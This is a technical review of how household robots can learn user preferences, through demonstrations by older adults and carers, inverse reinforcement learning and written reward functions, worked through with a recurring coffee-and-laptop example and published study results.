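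Afterwards, participants gave significantly more positive answers to eight of 12 questions about how useful and easy to use a robot would be. They were also more open to a robot's help with 18 of 58 household tasks. If the visit had changed nothing, 58 tests at the usual 5% threshold would have produced about three significant results by chance, so 18 is hard to attribute to chance. But the study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the robot. In the closing interview, participants said their opinions had hardly changed. Beer and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire gave a different result because its more specific questions gave people more to base their answers on.

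The participants only watched the robot work by itself, so their higher ratings for ease of use don't show that they would find it easy to teach. They could feel more positive about owning a robot and still dislike teaching it.

The light switch task gave the participants a realistic view of robot learning, because the robot failed before it succeeded. Seven of the 12 complained about its speed and thought it needed too many attempts for such a simple task. Yet seven of the 12 accepted that a robot would make mistakes while learning, and another four had mixed feelings but would accept mistakes that did not damage the home. A robot that learns slowly may therefore frustrate older users even if its mistakes do no harm.

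### Voice control and its limits

Many older adults would rather talk to a robot than move it. In *Challenges for Service Robots*, 61% of older users chose voice commands as a way to operate a robot, compared with 30% for a touch screen and 4% for a keyboard or buttons. All participants in the home study by Ajaykumar and colleagues said speech was the most familiar method they could imagine. Notre Dame's *Older adults don't speak 'robot,' study finds* reports that older adults prefer to speak naturally to a robot that fetches things rather than use a more restricted interface.

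Everyone interviewed for *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* also preferred voice control, so the preference isn't unique to older people. The interviewees also wanted the robot to confirm that it had understood, preferably with a sound, because the robot might be out of sight.

Most of these preferences concern an imagined robot that understands what people say. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, the researchers simulated voice control by steering the robot with a game controller, and assumed the technology would work as expected. Such a study can show whether people like speaking to a robot, but not how they would react if it kept misunderstanding them.

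A command also conveys less about the reward than a demonstration does. One participant in the home study imagined telling a robot to dust the fan blades in the dining room that day. That command specifies the task, the place and the time, but not how close the arm may come to the lamp. The user could also state that limit, but the pretrained models that Li and colleagues tested often ignored such instructions.

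Preference queries are another way to avoid moving the arm. Answering one takes little strength, but the user must see both trajectories and remember the first while watching the second, which could be hard for someone with poor eyesight or memory. In these studies, older and disabled participants taught, commanded, watched or discussed robots, but did not answer such queries. Participants in Patel and Chernova's interviews came closest to doing so, but the interviews did not cover how a robot should move.

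### When a carer or partner does the teaching

A carer or relative can do the physical work that an older person cannot. The participants in the home study already relied mainly on their families for help with technology, and one couple wanted their relatives to be able to program the robot too. During the sessions, partners reminded each other of forgotten steps, pointed out errors and offered encouragement. One couple thought it would be easiest for one of them to handle the arm and the other the screen.

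However, the person who demonstrates may not want the same thing as the person the robot serves. Suppose a hurried carer teaches the coffee task on behalf of the careful user. Even if the demonstration is flawless, the robot learns the carer's reward and takes path A, straight over the laptop, so the user loses 2 points of reward on every trip. Carers' views differed from users' in *Challenges for Service Robots*, where 85% of carers chose voice control, compared with 61% of the older users.

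The 94-year-old's husband suggested that he guide the arm while she decided which objects the robot should use, and when and where it should put them. This would give her a say in the task, but his movements would still determine the arm's route and how close it came to other things. The robot would need another way to learn her preferences about both, such as asking her to comment on the finished motion.

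*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of carers as teachers over several visits. The researchers will recruit professionals, such as nurses and therapists, as well as relatives, friends and neighbours of older adults. None will have a background in robotics or computer science. The carers will teach a pair of robot arms without live help from a robotics expert, in the same home-like laboratory that Beer and colleagues used.

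One group will make three visits. In the first, they will practise breaking tasks into smaller skills and watch videos of an expert doing the same. In the second, they will get comments on their plans from a large pretrained model and be able to see what the robot has learned, either on the real arms or in augmented reality, which overlays a simulated robot on the room. In the third, they will choose their own tasks and get the same feedback. The other group will skip the first visit. If the first group does better, the reason could be the extra practice rather than the videos, although Moorman and colleagues intend to adjust for the number of visits.

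They will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how accurately the carers judge its performance, and the carers' workload and trust. These measures would show whether carers can teach a robot at home, but not whether the older person would be happy with how it does the task.

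## What can a robot infer from demonstrations, and what does it get wrong?

A few demonstrations can show a robot roughly how a user trades one feature off against another, but not whether the user meant everything they did. When the robot uses inverse reinforcement learning, more than one reward function always fits the demonstrations. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a useless one in which every weight is zero, because all trajectories then score the same and any of them counts as best.

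### Matching the features of the demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by not requiring their program to find the true reward. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Their program therefore measures the average features of the demonstrations and looks for a way of acting with the same averages.

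A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Its average features are

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

where φ(sₜ) is the list of features at moment t, E stands for the average over many runs, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later moments count less. If the reward is a weighted sum, the policy earns w · μ(π) on average. Two policies with the same μ therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the robot can do as well as the user without knowing what the user wants.

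The program starts with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the user's demonstrations score higher than every policy tried so far by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It adds this policy to the ones already tried and repeats until no weights give the demonstrations a noticeable margin. The result can be a mixture, in which the robot picks one of several policies at random before each run.

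To test the method, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from avoiding all collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. The program reproduced the general character of every style. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into those ahead. The program learned a large positive weight for the middle lane (0.81) and a tiny positive one for collisions (0.009), which implies that the driver slightly preferred to crash. The weights were therefore not a reliable account of the driver's wishes, even though the car behaved correctly, and Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that they will be.

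The method does come with a guarantee about performance. It is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features, ε is the largest acceptable loss of reward and δ is the risk of exceeding it. With two features, a 5% risk and a loss of up to a tenth of the largest possible total reward, m comes to about 1,750. No user would give that many. The formula allows for the worst case, though, and two minutes of driving were enough in the test.

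A robot that matches the average of a user's demonstrations also counts the user's mistakes in that average. If the hurried user in the coffee example takes path A four times and the longer path B once by accident, the robot will aim for the average length of all five trips.

### Choosing the least committed explanation

Different policies can have the same average features. Suppose a user demonstrates path A once and path B once, with an average length of 1.5 and an average laptop exposure of 0.5. The robot could match these averages by alternating between A and B or by always taking C, and feature matching gives it no reason to prefer either.

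*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved this by choosing the probabilities with the highest *entropy*, which means spreading them as evenly over the paths as the averages allow. In this case each path gets a probability of one third. The paper showed that, when actions have predictable results, this method also leads to the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, P(path | w) ∝ exp(w · Φ). To find the weights, the program compares the demonstrations with its own predictions. It raises a feature's weight if the demonstrations contain more of that feature than it predicted, lowers the weight if they contain less, and stops when the averages match.

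The formula also handles imperfect demonstrations. A competing method looked for a reward under which the demonstrated path scores clearly higher than all others, but often no such reward exists when people make mistakes. The model by Ziebart and colleagues only treats a poor path as less likely than a good one.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested a reward-learning program on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The program used a fifth of the usable trips to learn weights for 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. It then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and destination. On average, 78.8% of the predicted distance matched the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. The best competing reward-learning method reached 77.7%, a small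 but statistically significant difference. Because the program learned one reward for all the drivers together, the test provides little evidence of how well it would capture one person's preferences.

### Keeping several explanations in play

A single set of weights doesn't show how little evidence may support it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead uses Bayes' rule to combine prior knowledge with evidence from a person's actions into a belief over all possible reward functions. A robot with such a belief can tell which weights it is still unsure of, and it needs to know this before it can ask a useful question.

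As Ziebart and colleagues describe it, the Bayesian method looked at one action at a time:

P(a | s, w) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a))

Here Q* is the total reward a person would get by taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. Because the model assigns probabilities to one action at a time, it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first stretch of road. At the first junction the person has two equally good options, so the model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and each of the others 25%. A formula that assigns probabilities to whole paths gives each route a third. Bıyık and colleagues combine the two ideas by keeping a belief over the weights and updating it with the probability of the whole trajectory.

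In the coffee example, with β = 1, one demonstration changes the robot's starting belief of 0.50 in "careful" as follows.

| Demonstrated path | Probability, hurried user | Probability, careful user | Belief in "careful" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

For path B, the last column is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.19) = 0.78. Path C lies exactly halfway between the other two, but it is slight evidence against "careful" because the hurried user cares less about the difference between the paths and so takes path C more often.

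If a hurried user's hand slips and the arm drifts around the laptop, the robot sees the same path B and makes the same update, so it becomes 78% sure that a hurried user is careful. The model allows for such slips by assigning a 19% chance that a hurried user demonstrates path B, but the user still has to do extra work to correct the robot. The robot should switch to path A once its belief in "careful" falls below one third. One demonstration of A would have been enough without the slip, but after the slip it lowers the belief only to 39%, so the user has to give another.

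These figures depend on β, and a robot that assumes the wrong value will learn too much or too little from each demonstration. They also depend on a sum over all possible paths, which the model divides by. That sum has three terms here, but for a real arm it covers infinitely many trajectories, so programs have to estimate it. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for the belief after the demonstrations leaves the sum out. Omitting it in the coffee example would raise the belief in "careful" after path B to 0.88 instead of 0.78.

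### Why several rewards fit the same demonstrations

Even if the robot's model of the person is exactly right and the person makes no mistakes, the demonstrations may fit more than one set of weights. For each of the three coffee paths, length and laptop exposure add up to 2, so adding the same number to both weights changes every path's score equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The table shows the careful user's true weights and two alternatives. The last two columns give the rewards of a short and a long route after someone removes the laptop.

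| Weights (length, exposure) | Probability of path B | Short route, no laptop | Long route, no laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3 (true) | 0.67 | −1 | −2 |
| 0, −2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

A user with the weights in the last row likes long routes for their own sake. As long as the laptop stays where it is, no number of demonstrations can rule this out. Once the laptop is gone, the robot might still carry the coffee the long way round an empty table.

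A demonstration in the changed scene separates the three candidate sets of weights. If they start out equally likely and the user takes the short route once, their probabilities become 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. After three such demonstrations, they are 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Three more demonstrations of path B with the laptop in place would have left all three probabilities at one third.

Varied demonstrations help because they separate features that otherwise change together. The taxi data was varied, and because Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's weights do not depend on the destination, they could fit one reward to thousands of trips across the city. A user at home is more likely to demonstrate a task a few times at the same table. The novices in Sena and Howard's study often gave demonstrations that resembled earlier ones. When a robot infers a reward, repeating a scene is even less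 useful than it appears.

### When people do not demonstrate what they want

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people can give nearly optimal demonstrations, but Bıyık argues in his thesis that they rarely can, partly because robots are hard to steer. Errors that always go in the same direction do more harm than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many demonstrations. For example, if a robot arm's joints make it hard to guide the arm around the left side of a laptop, the user will keep guiding it around the right, and the robot may wrongly infer that the user prefers that side.

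People's attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Kwon and others (2020), cited by Bıyık and colleagues, found that people facing a risk consistently play safe or consistently gamble, depending on what they stand to gain or lose, even when this is not the best choice. Suppose the short route to the table carries a 5% risk of spilling the coffee. A spill would reduce the user's reward by 10 points, so the risk reduces it by 0.5 points on average, while the detour reduces it by 1 point. A cautious user takes the detour anyway. A robot that assumes people maximise their average reward will conclude that a spill probably reduces the user's reward by more than 20 points, because only then is the detour the better choice. It may then refuse to carry a full cup.

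Some people demonstrate well but don't want the robot to do what they did. Basu and others (2017), as Bıyık and colleagues report, suggest that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive in their own demonstrations. Someone might likewise carry their own coffee over a laptop because they trust their hands, but want a robot to go round it. If this person demonstrates path A three times, the robot becomes more than 99% sure that it is dealing with the hurried user, because the update treats each repetition of the habit as independent evidence. Practice or better control of the arm would not help this user.

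It is unclear how common this is with household robots, since the evidence comes from driving, where people may be especially nervous about handing over control. Still, it would affect any method that learns only from what people do. To discover the difference, the robot has to get the user's opinion of its behaviour.

### Detecting features that the user neglected

The user may also care about something but fail to show it. They may keep a mug upright and avoid knocking things over, but vary its distance from the laptop from one demonstration to the next. A standard learner infers from this variation that the distance doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call a feature underspecified when it matters to the user but the teaching did not convey it reliably.

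They describe the problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁ + β₂w₂Φ₂ + …)

where τ (tau) is the demonstrated trajectory, wᵢ is the weight the user truly puts on a feature, and βᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of the two enters the formula. If it is close to zero, the user may not care (w is zero) or may not have paid attention (β is zero), and more data of the same kind can't settle which.

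The robot can detect that something is unresolved by checking how much a feature varies across demonstrations. People who are trying to control a feature keep it roughly constant, so its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is low. If five demonstrations pass the laptop at 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 cm, the sample variance is 0.5 cm². If they pass it at 10, 45, 22, 60 and 33 cm, it is about 380 cm².

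Whether a variance is high depends on the feature and the task. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate many demonstrators in advance, some of whom try to control the feature while others ignore it, and record how much it varies in each case. The robot then considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains the variances it has measured. Four features give 16 possible sets, and eight give 256. To keep the number down, a large language model first removes features, such as the distance from an apple, that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

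The robot then tells the user which features it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns from the old and new demonstrations together, it gives the named features a high β in the new ones and a low β in the old ones. It does the opposite for the other features, because the user probably neglected them while concentrating on the named ones.

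This cue can mislead the robot. If someone always carries coffee straight over the laptop out of habit, the variance is low, so the robot would classify the feature as well taught. It could make the same mistake if the laptop never moved and never came near the path. Merker and colleagues mention an earlier method by Peng and others (2023) that looks for missing situations instead of neglected features, by diagnosing the robot's failures and asking for corrections. Filtering out whatever a typical person would ignore is also risky in a robot meant to learn what one particular person wants. For example, a user whose apple is a fragile ornament would need another way to tell the robot that.

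### Does asking for targeted demonstrations work?

Merker and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, on an arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. The reward had four features: the distance from a laptop, the distance from a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. Simulated users gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five that concentrated on whichever features the robot asked about. When the robot chose features based on variance, it generally learned a better reward from fewer demonstrations than when it chose them at random. There was less room for improvement when the neglected feature was the height above the table, because paths that suited the other three features tended to be at a good height anyway.

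The simulated users followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, which favours the method. Twelve people then guided a real arm by hand as it carried a mug. All of them knew the four goals from the start. Each person gave new demonstrations in three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about.

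Each learned reward's score was the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, as a share of the range across all test trajectories. The score rose by 0.021 on average after the robot had named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. The difference was statistically significant, though a gain of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range.

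Most of the gain depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. When the researchers weighted old and new demonstrations equally, the score fell by 0.017, even after the robot had named the feature. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. This weighting is justified only if the robot has reason to believe that the person was concentrating on that feature, and asking the person to do so gives it that reason. After watching the robot move, participants often misidentified the feature it had got wrong.

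Naming a feature didn't always tell people what to demonstrate. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it how close it could safely go, while others stayed as far away as possible. The spread of distances was more than twice that of demonstrations without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, and having the robot first ask whether the feature matters at all, so that users who don't care about it can skip the extra demonstrations.

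The requests also did not make teaching feel easier. Workload scores on the NASA-TLX hardly differed, since participants had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five people preferred to hear the name of the feature, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The participants were 28.5 years old on average and had moderate experience with robots, so the study does not show whether novices or older adults could give better demonstrations in response to such requests.

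A larger gap in the evidence is that the study did not test whether variance reveals what real people have neglected, because the researchers chose which feature was underspecified and always had the robot name the correct one. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used the same diagnosis to choose preference queries, which demand much less physical effort than new demonstrations. They again supplied the correct diagnosis in their study with people. In their simulations, when the robot misdiagnosed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started with a worse reward, until the answers to its queries made up for the loss.

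### Learning from ranked and flawed demonstrations

A person who can't demonstrate a task well may still know which of their attempts was better. Suppose the careful user can't get the arm around the laptop and manages only paths A and C. If the robot treats both as ordinary demonstrations, its belief in "careful" falls from 0.50 to 0.12, and it will take path A. If the user instead ranks C above A, the belief rises from 0.50 to 0.66, because a careful user would rank them that way 73% of the time and a hurried one only 38%. The robot then takes path B, which the user couldn't demonstrate.

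A robot can do about as well as the demonstrations by matching the user's average features, and it can do better by learning from rankings which changes in those features make a demonstration better. However, the user has to do the ranking, and it only provides information about features that differ between the demonstrations. In 2019, Brown, Goo and Niekum tried to spare the user this work with a method that ranks the demonstrations automatically. They also aimed for the robot to do better than the person who gave the demonstrations.

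Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate how expert each demonstrator is, which could help in a home where both a carer and the user teach the robot. In the coffee example, a demonstration of path B by someone with a β of 2 would raise the belief in "careful" to 0.91, while the same demonstration by someone with a β of 0.5 would raise it only to 0.67. Estimating expertise helps when the carer and the user differ in how well they control the arm, but not when they want different things.

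Hwang and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to combine demonstrations with spoken or written instructions, which help the robot decide between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. For example, a careful user who has shown path B could add that the robot should stay away from the laptop. The robot would then no longer have to consider that the user might just enjoy long routes.

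## How reliable is a reward function that someone writes down?

A written reward function usually works in the situations its author tried but is much less reliable elsewhere, even when the author is an expert. It has the advantage that nobody has to move a robot arm, so weak hands and stiff joints can't distort it. Instead, the author has to translate their idea of good performance into features and numbers.

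### Writing a reward by trial and error

To write a reward function, a person chooses features and gives each a weight. The robot works out which behaviour earns the highest total reward, either by planning or by reinforcement learning. The person watches the result, changes a feature or a weight, and runs it again until satisfied. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

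A feature that the designer leaves out of a reward function has a weight of zero. In the coffee example, the careful user's true weights are −1 for length and −3 for laptop exposure. If the designer forgets about the laptop and writes only the −1 for length, path A scores −1 and path B scores −2, so the robot carries the coffee straight over the laptop. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the same problem with a vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking it over, but has to think of it in advance.

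A wrong weight can be harder to notice. In the original scene, path B beats path A whenever the penalty for exposure is larger than the penalty for length. Suppose the author starts with −1 for length and −0.5 for exposure, sees the coffee pass over the laptop, and changes −0.5 to −1.1. The robot now takes path B, as it would with the true weights, so the author can't tell from this scene that the exposure weight is still wrong, and stops. Later, a chair beside the table makes the detour 3 units long. The careful user would still want the detour, which scores −3 by the true weights against −4 for the direct path. By the written weights, however, the direct path scores −2.1 and the detour −3, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again.

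### Driving rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on learning to drive by reinforcement learning and examines ten of them in depth. The eight author teams who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the reward had all written a weighted sum, then adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

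Knox and colleagues then compared two trajectories. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked, which almost everybody would prefer. They could calculate scores for both trajectories using the reward functions from nine of the ten papers, and in seven the crash scored higher.

The other two rewards ranked the trajectories correctly but still made driving worthwhile at a high risk of crashing. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving then earns more on average than staying parked unless at least one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for all nine rewards and compared it with rough estimates of how often people crash. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would earn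 more on average by driving than by staying parked.

One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. One argument for a small crash penalty is that with a large one, a car that drives badly at first might learn never to leave its parking space. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

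In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included rules of thumb such as staying near the centre of the lane. Extra reward that guides a learner towards success is called *reward shaping*. It can speed up learning but can also change which behaviour scores best. According to one of the papers, its cars failed to take the best line partly because they kept trying to return to the centre of the track.

Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes, not ways of achieving them. This advice is harder to follow in a home, where users often care how the robot does a task. A careful user may dislike the robot carrying coffee above a laptop even if the cup has a lid. Another user may only want to avoid damage from spills, so a detour around the laptop would be pointless with a lid on. The person writing the reward function has to know which user the robot is serving.

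The paper derives eight checks for a reward function from its findings, most of which don't require training a robot. Besides comparing trajectories and break-even points, a designer can look for features that are missing or counted twice. For example, with weights of −1 for length and −1.5 for exposure, the coffee robot takes path B. If the designer adds a penalty of −1 for each second, and each unit of length takes a second, the robot switches to path A because length is counted twice and its effective weight is now −2.

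### What thirty practitioners wrote for a simple task

The driving papers show finished rewards but not how they were designed. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people from four US research universities design a reward for a small simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. All had used or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students or advanced undergraduates.

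The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward per step for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

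One participant chose rewards of −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1, which are a sensible ranking of how good each state is. But the program adds up its rewards over time, so its best strategy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, earning 0.3 on almost every step, and never look for food. A household robot could fail in the same way. If it earned a point for every second the cup was away from the laptop, its best strategy would be to hold the coffee in a far corner and never deliver it.

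In a study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of the 30 participants rated how good each state was in itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the intended behaviour, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 people had written a reward that did not describe the task in general. The researchers tested the rewards with a method that calculates nearly the best possible behaviour for each one, so poor learning by the program can't explain the failures.

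The participants could have avoided the problem by giving one point for each step without hunger and nothing else. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped theirs. The task was artificial and time was short, so the failure rate may not apply to professional projects. But the task involved only four numbers and had a clear definition of success, which household tasks usually lack.

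### Rewards that fit only one learning algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the learning algorithm its author used for testing. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*. They gave one reward function to two common learning algorithms, DDQN and A2C, and trained each for a million steps (5,000 episodes of 200 steps). On average, the program trained with DDQN spent 232,055 steps without hunger, and the one trained with A2C spent 107.

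Changing how heavily a program discounts later rewards can have a similar effect. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a program performed with each, once with later rewards given almost full weight (γ = 0.99) and once with them discounted more heavily (γ = 0.8). The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

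Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest arrangement, the researchers classed 15 (68%) as having overfitted. One person had tried a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN, but submitted another that gave only 1,031.

The 68% figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. A final reward counted as overfitted if any of the person's other attempts beat it with any one of three algorithms, by a margin equal to 2% of the training steps. The risk is greatest for robots that use reinforcement learning. If a manufacturer updated such a robot's learning software, a reward that used to work could stop working. A robot that can plan its path directly, like the one in the coffee example, has less of this problem, but it would still follow a reward that describes the wrong task.

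### Treating the written reward as evidence

People often write a reward function that works in the situations they have in mind but fails in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in the context in which the designer wrote it.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the scenes they test. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, express this as a version of the Boltzmann-rational model:

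P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ; w))

Here w̃ is the list of written weights, w is the list of true weights, and M is the test scene. ξ (xi) is the trajectory the robot would follow in that scene if it used the written weights, and R(ξ; w) is the true reward of that trajectory. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to form a belief about the true weights.

In the coffee example, the author wrote −1 and −1.1 and saw the robot take path B. Suppose the robot knows that the weight on length is −1 but considers three values equally likely for the weight on exposure. Suppose also that β is 1, and that half of the rewards the author could have written lead to path A and half to path B.

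| True weight on exposure | Chance of writing a reward that leads to B | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| −1.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| −3 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The robot now assigns the highest probability to −3, although the author wrote −1.1. It has learned only that the author was satisfied with path B, and someone who cares a lot about the laptop would be most likely to accept that path.

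When the chair makes the detour 3 units long, the direct path has an average reward of −2.91 under this belief and the detour has −3. A robot that maximises the average would therefore narrowly choose the direct path, which the careful user doesn't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the belief to plan *risk-averse* behaviour, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. A simple risk-averse rule compares the worst cases. The direct path could score as low as −4, while the detour always scores −3, so the robot takes the detour. But under this rule, a user whose true weight is −0.5 would lose 1.5 points on every trip.

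Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach can reduce the side effects of badly written rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be one that a designer can write. The robot can therefore consider that the designer may want something more complicated than the short formula they wrote. But it cannot infer the weight of a feature that it does not measure.

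Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for inverse reward design. Many of their participants' rewards worked when the food and water were close together but not when they were far apart, which is the type of error the method assumes.

### Designing a reward for one scene at a time

If the robot can interpret a written reward in context, the author no longer needs to find one set of weights that works everywhere. Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward for each scene. The robot multiplies the evidence:

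P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Suppose the author writes a second reward just for the scene with the chair and adjusts it until the robot takes the long detour. The second reward doesn't have to agree with the first. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability the robot assigns to the true value, −3, rises from 49% to 74%. The average reward of the direct path falls to −3.47, so even a robot that isn't especially cautious takes the detour.

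Ratner and colleagues compared designing one reward for all the scenes together with designing a separate reward for each scene. Each participant did both. In an online study, 30 people used sliders to set the reward's weights for a path across a grid. Another 60 people did the same for a simulated seven-joint arm in a household scene. The arm's reward had four features: its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table.

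Averaged over the two studies, designing a separate reward for each scene took 51.4% less time than designing a single joint reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new scenes. Participants also rated it as easier. In the grid study, the average rating of ease and speed was 5.49 for separate rewards and 2.35 for the joint reward. Some of the benefit came from treating the rewards as evidence, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the joint reward. This reduced its regret, but separate rewards were still significantly better.

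In further grid experiments, the method helped most when each scene contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every scene contained all five, the two methods performed about equally, because the author had to balance all the features at once anyway. The time saved was significant with five scenes but not with three, seven or nine. Across a wider range of scenes, the method reduced time by an average of 25.7% and regret by an average of 43.6%.

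The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory and supplied the features, so participants had to find numbers that reproduced a known path. They did not have to decide what they wanted or what might matter.

### Letting the robot propose the next test

An author who designs one scene at a time still has to decide which scenes to try. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) gives this job to the robot. After each written reward, the robot updates its belief about the true weights and searches a large collection of possible scenes for the one with the highest *information gain*, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty after the author's next written reward. In the coffee example, the scene with the chair would be a useful proposal because −1.1 and −3 lead to different paths there but to the same path in the original scene.

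He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, using six features such as speed and distance from other cars. They revised their rewards over four rounds. The program chose new scenes by information gain, by how close the obstacles and other cars were, or at random.

The researchers didn't know the experts' true weights, so they counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, for example by colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Cars whose designers had seen the most informative scenes broke the fewest rules on average. Some of these scenes looked easy, but in one the car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars. In others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle and broke no rule, so counting collisions would not have found these scenes, but the experts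 still judged the driving to be poor.

To do this in a home, the robot would need a realistic simulation of the rooms and of how people might rearrange them. The designer would also have to revise the weights after each test, which the experts could do after ten minutes of practice with the features.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Watching a newly trained robot after every change takes time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and a program counts how often the written reward ranks them the same way. The result is the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

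σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that every ranking is reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with the driving reward, which gives 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of a completed trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward agrees with people's preferences on five of them and disagrees on one, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

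The score depends on which trajectories the person compares. The careful user ranks the three coffee paths B, C, A. The written weights of −1 and −1.1 give the same order, so they score a perfect 1. If the user also compares the direct path with the long detour around the chair, the reward's order differs from the user's on one pair out of four, and the score falls to 0.5.

Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient in the Hungry-Thirsty world by repeatedly choosing between two reward functions, with a ranking of 12 trajectories as a guide. They picked the one that led to better performance 65% of the time with the ranking alone, and 93% of the time when they could also see the coefficient. With the coefficient, their workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also faster on average, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the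 measured times did not include the time a person would need to produce the ranking.

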